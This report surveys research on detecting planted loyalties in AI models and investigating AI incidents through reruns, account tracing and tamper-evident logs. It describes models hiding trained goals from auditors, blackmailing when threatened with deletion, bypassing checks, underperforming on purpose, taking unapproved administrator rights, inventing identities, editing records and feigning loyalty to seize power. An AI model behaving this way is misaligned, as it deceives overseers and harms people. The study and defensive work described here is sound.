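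*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's hidden goal. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts and read its answers. Asking the model directly about its goal didn't work. Some of the successful methods used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns people can label.

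The April essay cites this game as proof that planting a goal can leave usable traces, because the auditors identified the goal after finding the data that had implanted it. The successful teams had both the data and the weights, so the result doesn't show how well auditors would do with the weights alone. An executive who had planted a loyalty could therefore make an audit much less likely to succeed by only letting auditors prompt the model, and could cite trade secrets as the reason.

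Researchers planted the goal of chasing a high score, but such a goal could also easily emerge by accident. A team could therefore have described it perfectly from the model's behaviour without knowing where it came from. The training data is better evidence of the goal's origin, because a large set of documents written to teach a model about a particular goal is unlikely to have got there by chance. To learn who put the documents there, the teams would have needed the change history.

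#### Fifty-six more models

Four teams are too few for reliable success rates, and people can't replay the game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI investigator and gave it 56 test models with 14 hidden behaviours between them. One was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and could make ten guesses about each model. The researchers repeated each audit 16 times.

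With ordinary conversation alone, a correct answer was among the ten guesses 35.5% of the time. The most useful tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the test model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the test model's internal activity helped less.

Audit success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. A person planting a loyalty can try several training methods and keep whichever is hardest to detect. Emergent motives may be hard to find for a different reason. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of the kind they used changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while a motive that emerges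 more gradually could be more spread out. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence against either a human power grab or a loss of control.

Many of the models admitted their hidden behaviour when asked, until the researchers trained them not to. If a model plainly knows about its loyalty but denies it, someone may have trained it to, which would be another sign of design. But a scheming model might also lie about a loyalty, and a model can honestly deny a habit it has never learned to describe.

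Confessions also need checking. When the researchers altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have. If a model altered this way said it was secretly loyal to the chief executive, its confession alone would be a poor reason to suspect the executive.

One of the 14 behaviours shows that auditors can find out whom a model favours without starting from a list of names. The model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everybody else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this. When the investigator had the model write the *user's* side of many conversations, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. Both versions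 had been trained not to confess, using the milder of two kinds of training.

### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models that were harder to catch. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model with public weights, on invented conversations. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help one particular politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. When both conditions held, each size showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. When the researchers substituted a different politician, the rate was at most 1%.

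The auditors could talk to the models but not look inside them. They used five fixed methods, including asking directly, writing the start of the model's answer for it, and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. They tried each method 30 times on each model at each level of knowledge. The researchers also made three models whose loyalty data was mixed with a much larger amount of ordinary conversation.

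| What the auditors knew | Detection by each method, main models | Detection by each method, diluted data |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden goals | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| The situation that set off the loyalty, but not the politician | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the situation | 0–17% | 0–3% |

The auditors failed in all 1,350 attempts on the three main models when they weren't given the politician's name, and succeeded in 21 of 450 (about 5%) when they were. Asking directly worked best on average, which is surprising given how badly it did in Anthropic's game. The name helped, which fits the argument for a short list of principals, but an auditor who had guessed the principal correctly would still usually have found nothing.

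Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor holds long conversations with a model, did no better at these levels. When the researchers gave it both the politician and the situation, it drew out the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50% of its audits of the main models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits even before loyalty training, apparently because it went along with whatever extreme scenario the auditor described.

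Auditors can correct for this by changing the name. On the middle-sized model, the five fixed methods drew out loyal behaviour in 18% of attempts when the name was that of the politician it was loyal to, and in 4 to 8% with four other politicians. A model that just goes along with extremists should do so for any of the five. Each loyal response therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2 to 5 in favour of loyalty to that politician, before allowing for the small samples. This comparison helps establish the motive, but an emergent loyalty could produce the same difference.

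How sharply the loyalty is limited to one person may be better evidence of where it came from. The researchers trained one extra model without any examples of refusing to help other politicians. It showed the same behaviour in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians, especially those politically similar to the intended one. (The true figure may be nearer 13, because the AI judge over-reported loyalty.) An emergent loyalty would probably also extend to similar people, since nobody would have trained the model to limit it, so a very sharp boundary would suggest design. No one has tested this on a loyalty that emerged by accident.

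Checking the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each diluted data set for how concerning they were.

| Share of the data that was planted | Conversations with the highest rating | Of those, planted |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

In the last row, a sample of 100 would contain about three planted conversations, so the check gave its highest rating to roughly one in three of them. Lamerton and Roger note that a single flagged conversation can be enough to start an investigation. But a real attacker might plant a far smaller share of conversations in a far larger data set. Other experiments have passed traits from one model to another through data that looked harmless, and an inspector who only reads the data could miss that entirely. A record of who supplied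 each batch would be useful even if the data looked harmless.

Searching for an unknown loyalty by questioning alone would take a very large number of audits. If auditors had 25 possible principals and 100 situations that might trigger a loyalty, and ran 20 audits on each combination, they would need 50,000 audits. With 2,000 insiders as the possible principals, they would need 4 million. These results apply to narrow loyalties in fairly small models, and access to the weights might have made detection much easier. But a customer or foreign government that can only send prompts to a model is in much the same position as these auditors.

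### When a loyalty incriminates nobody

If auditors find that a company's model is secretly loyal to its founder, the loyalty could still have arisen by accident. The April essay gives several reasons. A model has information about who made it, so helping its maker is a simple goal for it to learn. Serving the founder's interests may also have happened to earn high scores in training. And a model could learn loyalty from stories, since people and fictional characters are often loyal to those who created or raised them. Grok's searches for Musk's views may be an early example of accidental loyalty.

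The more often models become loyal to their company's founder by accident, the less a discovered loyalty suggests that the founder planted it. If one founder in 100 plants a loyalty and 20 companies in 100 end up with an accidentally loyal model, only one in 21 loyal models, or about 5%, is the result of a plot. To reach even odds, investigators would need further evidence that is 20 times more likely if the loyalty was planted than if it was accidental. If only one company in 1,000 ended up with an accidentally loyal model, a discovered loyalty would be about 91% likely to have been planted. Nobody knows which rate of accidental loyalty is closer to the truth.

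Researchers could start to find out by training models without any loyalty data and testing how they treat their makers. Lamerton and Roger took a small step in this direction by testing models that had not been trained to be loyal. However, they were checking for loyalty to a politician, and the models gave loyal-looking answers only after the auditors had supplied both the name and the situation.

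For now, the essay's author thinks a model's loyalty to a company insider might justify investigating the model further, but not the insider. Loyalty to someone famous, such as Grok's deference to Musk, is less incriminating because it can have a believable innocent explanation. This makes founders harder to incriminate than anyone else in the company. It also weakens deterrence, because threatening plotters with dismissal or prison works only if discovery can lead to a conviction, and a founder who can explain the loyalty innocently has less to fear.

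A loyalty that seems designed for concealment would be harder to explain away. In the essay, the author considers an excuse an employee might give, that the loyalty came from a test model whose transcripts had leaked into the training data, but doubts it would survive scrutiny. The excuse is not absurd, because Sheshadri and colleagues have published their test models and training data, including those for the preference for Russia. An investigator could compare the loyalty with these published examples. A leak should reproduce loyalty to the original principal, and it would be a remarkable accident if only the name had changed.

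What a founder does after learning of the loyalty is also evidence of whether they planted it. The essay's author thinks founders would be more likely to report an accidental loyalty than one they had planted, but guesses that at least two heads of AI companies would side with an accidentally loyal AI. A founder who keeps quiet may therefore have had nothing to do with creating the loyalty and still intend to use it.

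### The double-cross

A plotter who successfully tampers with a model may still not give it the motive they wanted. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a hypothetical attempt to make a model favour Kim Jong Un, which instead makes it favour authoritarian governments in general. The essay reports little evidence that such errors will be a serious obstacle, because two experiments produced loyalties that stayed within their intended limits. One of these was Lamerton and Roger's, but their extra model also helped similar politicians, which shows that keeping the loyalty narrow depended on careful training.

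The worst version for the plotter is a double-cross, in which AI systems that only seemed loyal take power for themselves, like the robot army in Davidson's example. Finnveden, a co-author of *AI-enabled coups*, has described such a double-cross.

| When | What to look at | If the AI is loyal to the plotter | If it only seems loyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Traces of tampering with its training | Whatever the plotter failed to hide | The same |
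| Before | The plotter's own tests of its loyalty | It passes | It passes |
| Before | What it does without telling the plotter | Little of importance | May make spare copies or obtain access the plotter never asked for |
| Before | The models it helps to train | Loyal to the plotter | May share its own aims instead |
| After | Orders that would reduce its power | It carries them out | It delays, reinterprets or refuses them |
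| After | The plotter's position | In charge | Removed, or kept as a figurehead |

Before the handover, the only sign of the double-cross would be what the AI hides from the plotter. To find it, the investigator has to compare the AI's activity logs with the plotter's secret instructions. The plotter may be willing to help at that point, since proof that the AI is deceiving them also proves that the plan will fail.

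An AI's obedience after it hands power to a person may be weak evidence of loyalty. Finnveden argued that if AI systems take over a country and then give power to the person who instructed them, this suggests that they are doing what people want. Someone replied that an AI with its own aims might still find humans useful for some time. Finnveden accepted that AIs certain to win in the end could keep a leader who thinks he or she is in charge, because this is convenient in dealing with other countries. Suppose that a loyal AI would always obey for the first year and that a disloyal one would have an 80% chance of doing so. A year of obedience would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.25 in favour of loyalty. Ordering the AI to give up control of the army would be a much better test, but by then it could be too late to act on a refusal.

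Finnveden's argument might deter some plotters. If a company takes measures against secret loyalties, plotters have less reason to attempt the handover that would expose everyone to a double-cross. But the April essay's author thinks many plotters would accept a 90% risk of AI takeover for a 10% chance of a superintelligence loyal to them. If so, evidence that an executive distrusted the company's AI is a weaker sign of innocence than it would be if plotters were cautious.

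A reader of the essay raised a related case, in which a chief executive strikes a deal with a model that already has its own hidden aims, and the model acts as if it were loyal for a while. Training would show no trace of this loyalty because nobody planted it, and tests on an earlier copy of the model might find no special regard for the executive. The evidence would be in what the two said to each other and what each did next.

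## Experiments that ask why a model acted

After a real incident, an investigator who still has the model can put it back in the same situation, change one thing, and see whether it acts the same way. This gives the investigator a way to test explanations when there is no planted motive to check them against. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper, develops this into a method for finding out why a model did something alarming. Its companion essay, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, calls this kind of investigation model forensics.

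These experiments are mainly meant to distinguish a misbehaving model from a confused one, but investigators can also use them to check whether an act depended on a person's instructions.

### Read the reasoning, then change one thing

In the essay's opening example, an AI company catches its model deleting code that monitors it. If the model was confused, and perhaps trying to make the system faster, the company could block destructive commands until a user approves them. If the model was deliberately escaping oversight, it would find a way around the block, so the company would need stronger and more expensive measures.

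The investigator first reads the model's chain of thought for possible explanations. That reasoning may be inaccurate, so the investigator then works out what each explanation predicts, edits the prompt or the surroundings, and reruns the model many times. For example, models working on maths problems sometimes disabled a mechanism that would shut them down, even when told not to. This looked like self-preservation, as it did in Palisade's experiment with o3, but the models were apparently confused about which instruction to follow. The behaviour disappeared when researchers made it clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths.

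The essay calls a bad act *misalignment* if the model knew it was going against the user's intent, and a *mistake* if the model didn't realise it was causing harm. An agent that steals files because an executive told it to fits neither definition, since it is doing what its user wants. So an investigator who suspects a human plot also has to consider obedience and choose reruns that test for it.

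| Change in the rerun | If the act stops | If the act continues |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the suspected instruction | The act depended on it | Something else was enough to cause the act |
| Reword one part of the instruction | That part mattered | The rest may have been enough |
| Add a clear prohibition from the operator | The agent would have obeyed a refusal | The agent is defying the operator or obeying someone else |
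| Give the same prompt to another company's model | The first model's training probably contributed | The prompt may be enough by itself |

Suppose the company whose agents hold unapproved administrator rights finds a line in the agents' system prompt telling them to remove anything that delays training. If the agents take the rights in 60 of 100 reruns with the line and 2 of 100 without it, the line clearly matters. But if the agents take the rights in only 2% of runs with the line, 20 reruns without it would show no cases about two-thirds of the time (0.98^20) even if the line had no effect. The investigator therefore needs many reruns of the original prompt for comparison.

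An instruction may have caused an act even if the act continues after an investigator deletes the instruction. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's funding pitch. The files showed that the company's main client was using the company's product to spy on an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the email for investors. Removing the ethically troubling material cut this to 35%, and removing several possible causes together cut it to about 3%. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made a difference only after the researchers had removed other causes. A plotter could exploit this by giving the same order in two places, so that deleting either copy alone would change nothing.

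### Why Kimi K2 Thinking skipped the errors

In one case from *Model Incrimination*, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, to add an automatic check to a software library and then save the change to the project. The check looks for type errors, which are places where code handles the wrong kind of data. The library already had a great many of these errors, so the new check blocked the model from saving its work. The model could either fix them all or break its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

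In its chain of thought, the model often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. If it was avoiding effort, it should take the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors. The rate did fall smoothly as the researchers removed errors. The model might also have misunderstood the task as requiring it to leave the errors alone. In that case, it should sometimes have said so when the researchers asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did.

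The researchers then tested whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove by letting it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. Only a broad review would catch the shortcut, so a model with something to hide should choose a narrow review more often after cheating than after honest work. Kimi did not choose it more often after cheating. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment, but warned that this could easily be wrong. The model might have suspected a test, found the choice confusing, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it.

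A newer model in the family, Kimi K3, also tends to cheat openly. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that K3 cheated in 83 of 120 coding exercises where a test contradicted the task. In 70 of the 83, it explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test. Yet K3 had never chosen a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, so a model's answers about what someone should do are a poor guide to its own behavior.

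Varying the effort involved could also help an investigator look for a human plot. At the company with the unapproved administrator rights, the investigator could give the agents the ordinary permission they lacked and rerun their task. If they took administrator rights only to get past the block, they should stop taking them. If they had been ordered to obtain those rights, they would probably take them anyway, unless they had also been told to wait for a blocked task as cover.

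### Blackmail and one line of a prompt

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarises the clearest example of a single instruction's influence, an experiment by Hopman and colleagues on models that blackmailed people when threatened with deletion. The prompt told the model to analyse its situation and "what that situation implies for your ability to continue pursuing your goals". Claude Opus 4.1 resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs with this line and 18% without it.

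On these figures, roughly four in five of the blackmail runs depended on the line. But the result doesn't show what the line's author wanted. The author might only have wanted the model to think carefully, or might have been a plotter who had discovered that the line led to blackmail. Because the model would receive the same words either way, the reruns would give the same 86% and 18%, and the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1.

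As with the executive's vague instruction to 1,000 agents, what the author knew from earlier trials would be better evidence of intent. Keeping the line after seeing the blackmail would look especially deliberate if a harmless wording had served the stated purpose just as well. An instruction that plainly ordered blackmail would itself show what the author wanted, and rerunning the model without it would show whether the model would blackmail without being told to.

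A model can mistake information for an instruction and act on it. In another case from the paper, DeepSeek R1 did badly on a maths test after reading documentation about what would happen if it scored too well. It often took the documentation as an instruction to underperform. An investigator who deleted the documentation and saw the scores improve could wrongly conclude that someone had ordered the poor performance.

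### The instructions with the largest effects

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much different parts of a model's situation affect unsanctioned behaviour. They varied 12 factors across 11 artificial environments, some of them versions of the same scenario, and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. In one environment, an assistant that sorted a chief executive's messages could hide one recommending that the company stop using the assistant.

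The researchers measured each factor by how much it multiplied the odds of misbehaviour. Doubling the odds raises a rate from 1% to about 2%, from 33% to 50%, or from 96% to about 98%. On the same scale, the line in the blackmail experiment multiplied the odds by about 28.

Four factors had the largest effects:

- a stated goal in the system prompt
- a conflict between the AI's goals or values and those of the people around it
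- an explicit instruction not to act in ways people would disapprove of
- an instruction to act independently or to consult people

When a stated goal or a conflict had a clear effect, it increased misbehaviour 92% of the time. Threats to the AI had less consistent effects, and it made little difference whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything.

Three of these four factors are sentences an operator might write. An operator can therefore make misbehaviour much more likely without meaning to, just by giving an agent a goal and telling it to work independently. Those instructions are ordinary, so finding them in a prompt is very weak evidence of a plot. A missing warning about acceptable behaviour is also weak evidence, because a hurried operator might easily leave it out.

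Large effects can also have innocent causes. In one environment, a user asked an assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Some recent Claude models almost always sent it unless there was a conflict of goals. Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models had often asked the user for clarification, which is a sensible response to a tense situation.

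The models misbehaved so rarely at first that Järviniemi and colleagues had to redesign the environments to provoke them. This can create a false result. If researchers adjust a scenario that includes a threat until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat, the rate of misbehavior may fall only because the original version happened to produce an unusually high rate. The team reduced this problem by testing their adjustments on random combinations of factors. Investigators have a similar problem after an incident, since they are examining that case because the model behaved badly.

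### Rerunning a real intrusion

Anthropic (2026) applied the method to the incidents in which Claude models reached the real systems of outside organisations during hacking exercises. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target. Anthropic restarted the model partway through the transcript, adding different information each time.

| What Anthropic added | Reruns in which the model acted on the real company's systems |
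|---|---|
| Nothing | About 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | About 67% |
| A banner saying that access was not permitted | About 23% |
| A note prohibiting access, as if from the operator | 0% |

The registration record made little difference because the model had already recognised the company was real. It had assumed the company was part of the exercise. The original prompt hadn't specified which systems the model could attack, and a clear prohibition was enough to stop it. This suggests the model wasn't defying its operator, but it doesn't show that the operator left out the prohibition on purpose.

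The position of an instruction can matter as much as its wording. Claude Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when Anthropic reminded it of the limits of its task immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. An investigator who inserts a prohibition just before the harmful act will therefore overestimate how well the same prohibition would have worked in the original system prompt, perhaps hundreds of steps earlier.

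Reruns can also show that what happened was unusual. In another incident, an internal research model recognised a real company's name and broke off its attack. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point, it backed down within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, so the incident was weaker evidence of restraint than it first appeared.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first gave this too much weight. When separate copies of the model saw the results of its commands one at a time, they judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. A model may therefore understand things when asked separately that it doesn't use in its reasoning during a task. Similarly, Kimi's correct answers in the third person don't prove that it was thinking clearly when it took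 the shortcut.

### Agents that nobody told to deceive

AISI also had an incident in July 2026, in which an agent invented online identities to get malicious code into an open-source project. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These totals are slightly higher than the Institute for Security and Technology's. Agents also sent people harmful files, planted hidden instructions for other AI systems, and left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. When someone challenged the malicious code, the agent responsible edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

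AISI concluded that the agent "was never instructed to deceive" and had turned to deception to complete its task. The institute had set the task itself, and its staff reviewed all the runs with automated searches and expert reading. One possible explanation they found was that some prompts were faulty and led the agent to believe it could succeed only by exceeding the intended limits. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompts can't be the whole cause.

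The prompts didn't forbid the agents to manipulate people or misuse their internet access. AISI says it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions, although its own researchers had found that instructions of this kind had some of the largest effects in artificial environments. Willison wasn't surprised that agents with open internet access and no hacking filters had attacked real targets. His criticism of the precautions is fair, but the agents still had to come up with the false identities themselves.

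Messages between agents make the removal test harder to interpret. If deleting a message stopped a later agent from misbehaving, the message would have caused the behaviour, but another agent could have written it. An investigator would have to trace the message back to whoever first wrote it, as the outside researchers tried to do with the message board in the Hugging Face case.

AISI also couldn't be sure that the agent knew it was deceiving real people. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent reasoned that GitHub was probably "genuinely real" but still seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. Under the definitions used in model forensics, the deception could be misalignment or partly a mistake. Either way, AISI found no order from a person to deceive anyone.

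### Incomplete replays and models that suspect a test

Several motives can lead to the same act, and a rerun can rule out only the explanations someone has thought of. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of misaligned models read too much into behaviour, partly because their experiments don't isolate its cause well enough. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* therefore recommends combining several tests with different weaknesses. Its authors expect the method to work on powerful AI systems but not on superintelligent ones. Even before superintelligence, a capable model with bad aims might act only when it had a plausible excuse.

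A faithful rerun needs the full transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time. These aren't enough if the agent used live websites or dealt with people, because an investigator can't make a software maintainer respond as if for the first time. Another AI model can generate the missing responses, but the agent may notice that they're invented or react differently to them. The original model also has to be available, and OpenAI has restricted access to the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack.

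Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or misbehave because it thinks the situation isn't real. Some Gemini models have recognised what behaviour a test was looking for and deliberately produced it.

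Suspecting a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. Singh and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5 acted almost the same whether or not it mentioned a possible test. More realistic tests may also help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test runs that none of the models studied could reliably tell from real use, but still lists awareness of testing among its limitations. An investigator's safest comparison is between reruns that look equally artificial and differ only in the suspected instruction. Even then, a model that guessed the test's purpose could ignore an order it would follow in real use.

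### Instructions held in the weights

Editing the prompt can't remove an instruction that someone has trained into the weights. If the company's agents keep taking administrator rights after an investigator has deleted every suspicious line from the prompt, the cause could be a planted loyalty or a habit that emerged by accident. *FALC* (2026), a research agenda for AI forensics, predicts that investigators of maliciously trained models will ask whether the behaviour was intended. Changing the prompt can't answer that, and asking the agents may not either, since Sheshadri and colleagues built models that wouldn't admit to their planted behaviours.

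Comparing differently trained models can at least show that training contributed. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with an impossible task and a message board where other agents had left notes on how to carry out the attack. None of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked. But a version of Claude Opus 4.8 attacked in 38% of runs after researchers trained it in conditions that encouraged cheating.

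That result supports OpenAI's explanation that rewarding rule-breaking could lead to such an attack without anyone ordering it. But the comparison has the same weakness as the blackmail experiment. Anthropic's researchers encouraged the cheating on purpose, but a careless developer could encourage it by accident through badly designed exercises, and the resulting models might behave identically.

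Even a developer with full access may not find the cause of a model's behaviour. Anthropic searched its training data and earlier versions of its models for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning about whether its surroundings were real. It found milder examples in training, and evidence that more alignment training reduced the problem, but no definite cause. An outsider trying to find out whether someone had planted a behaviour would usually have much less access.

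## Records and audits that would settle the question

Investigators need records made before anything looked wrong, preferably held by someone the suspect couldn't overrule, because rerunning a model can't recover an order that nobody recorded. The Philadelphia police had no such records in July 2026, when an AI agent sent them a false tip about a murder.

### A false tip about a murder

Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The tip arrived at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website that collects tips about open cases. In it, the model claimed to recall a person "matching the description" near the street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch.

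The police could see the tip's wording, when it was sent and which case it concerned. A human hoaxer, a person sending hoaxes through a chatbot, or an agent acting alone could have sent the same tip. It went to spam, and no homicide detective received it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the website's records only after Anthropic told them about it.

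Anthropic could see much more than the police, who had no access to Claude's instructions. It had set Claude to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. They are the evidence that this was a mixed case, in which a careless operator ran an agent that overstepped. Claude may also have broken its instructions, since a false murder tip is arguably destructive.

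Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026) also gives 7 October for the notice, but *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) gives 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Much of the delay seems to come from the order in which Anthropic searched its records. Park (2026), summarising the company's report for a Korean developers' forum, writes that the review began in July with hacking tests that should have been offline, then moved to tests with deliberate internet access, and only then to less serious behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some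 that it should have included. Staff discovered the gap in August, while assembling transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth break-in among the missing ones. They then searched 481 million transcripts for anything as serious as the break-ins, and a polite message on a public form is easy to miss in a search like that.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the tip and similar incidents as minimal, which is a fair assessment of the tip because nobody read it. But if Anthropic had not come forward, the police would probably never have learned that an AI wrote the tip, let alone what the AI's operator had asked for.

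### Tracing an agent to an account

*Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a way for victims to find the account behind an agent. Only the company that hosts the model can see that account, but it can't see what the agent does in the outside world. Investigators can already use legal requests to link an agent's actions to an account, but each case takes a separate inquiry across several organisations, and agents can cause incidents much faster than investigators can complete these inquiries.

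The proposed method uses a *canary*, a distinctive item that someone places where the agent will read it. An authority, such as a police force or a website's abuse team, acts for the victim in four steps:

1. It puts the canary into something the agent is about to read, such as a reply to a scam message. If it can't contact the agent, it plants the canary somewhere the agent is likely to go next.
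2. It notes when the agent read the canary, then sends the canary and a narrow time window to each vendor.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window.
4. The vendor produces a ranked list of matching sessions and their accounts. It can warn or suspend an account itself, or give the results to the authority for further investigation.

The simplest canary is an unusual string of characters, such as an invented reference number. In the paper's tests, vendors could recover every such string that reached the model intact. But an operator who wants to avoid detection can have software rewrite everything before it reaches the model. To detect such operators, the paper uses combinations of ordinary properties, such as a caller's mood and the topic of conversation. In one test, the authority secretly picked five of 30 writing habits, which allows 142,506 combinations, and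 worked them into its messages. The vendor counted a session as a match if its detector found at least three of the five.

| Type of agent | Marked sessions found, no evasion | After general rephrasing | After rewriting aimed at the known properties | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Talks to people | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
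| Solves hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The last column matters most for a real search. If 10,000 conversations are active in the time window, a false-match rate of 1.5% would flag about 150 unrelated ones. A stricter version, requiring the vendor to find six of nine properties, would flag about 20 but would miss a fifth of the sessions it was meant to find. Someone would still have to read the matches before accusing anyone.

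Evading detection would also make a scam harder to run. With nine properties in each conversation, targeted rewriting lowered detection only from 100% to 84.7%, and it removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages. An operator could instead discard every conversation that might be marked, but against the stricter version, this would also discard 84% of the unmarked ones, which would ruin most scams.

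The method doesn't cover agents whose models run entirely on the operator's own machines, and it assumes the vendor is honest. That assumption fails when an executive misuses the vendor's own models, because the vendor's management would be under suspicion. An account can also point to the wrong person, as when the French-speaking activist used stolen keys.

The Philadelphia police might not have needed to plant a canary. Under the paper's method, any long passage can serve as one if it is unique within the time window, so the text of the murder page would probably have worked. But someone would first have had to suspect the tip. Anthropic was also both the vendor and the operator, so it would have been searching its own staff's sessions.

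Finding the owner doesn't show what the owner intended, because the match would be equally good whether the customer ordered the harassment or the agent turned to it by itself. If the vendor still has the session that the match leads to, an investigator can compare the prompts that reached the model with what the agent did. Those prompts wouldn't show the original orders if the operator's own software had converted them into something else first.

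### What the records would have to contain

To tell whether an AI acted on orders or on its own initiative, an investigator would want a provenance record, which shows who gave an instruction or made a change, when, and with whose approval.

| Subject | What each entry should include | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Full text, time, sender, and the earlier instruction it was meant to carry out | Whether a person or an agent first chose the harmful act |
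| Changes to prompts, training data and weights | The exact change, who made it, and a copy of the earlier version | When an altered instruction or planted loyalty appeared |
| Approvals | Who asked, who agreed, the reason given, and whether the approver was a person or an agent | Whether anyone independent could have refused |
| Credentials | Which key or password was used, where it was stored, and whether a person had to be present | Whether an agent could have acted in someone's name |
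| Senior staff's use of internal models | Prompts, computing time, and any exemption from monitoring | Whether someone at the top had private access |

The most valuable record is probably the link from each instruction to the one before it. At the company whose agents hold administrator rights that nobody approved, an investigator could start from the moment the agents got the rights and work backwards. If the links lead to an ordinary request to speed up training, with no mention of administrator rights, the agents probably chose the method. If they lead to a message from an executive asking for the rights, the executive chose it. If they end at a message with no known sender, the investigator at least knows where to look, which the outside researchers could not be sure of with the Hugging Face message board.

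A log also has to be nearly complete before the absence of an order is strong evidence against human direction. An investigator who starts at even odds and finds no order should put the chance of human direction at about 1% if the log misses one order in 100, and at 23% if it misses 30 in 100. The log's average miss rate understates the chance of missing a plotter's order, because a plotter will look for a channel the log doesn't cover.

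Senior staff are the most likely to find an exemption from logging because they can influence what the organisation records, as in ordinary insider monitoring. Exemptions should therefore be logged too. A log entry showing that an executive switched off logging for a project on 3 March would be a better lead than most of what the project's agents wrote.

### A log that is hard to rewrite

An *append-only* log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit or delete old ones. An administrator can usually override this restriction, and agents took administrator control of OpenAI's server in July 2026. A *hash chain* makes such tampering detectable. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter gives a completely different fingerprint, and with a good function nobody can feasibly construct another text with the same fingerprint.

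Each entry's fingerprint is calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁) and h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂). The three-entry chain below uses invented fingerprints, much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | What it records | Previous fingerprint | Its own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02, the executive's account asks for administrator rights for the agents | none | 7c1e |
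| 2 | 09:05, a second account approves | 7c1e | b840 |
| 3 | 09:06, the system grants the rights | b840 | 2fd9 |

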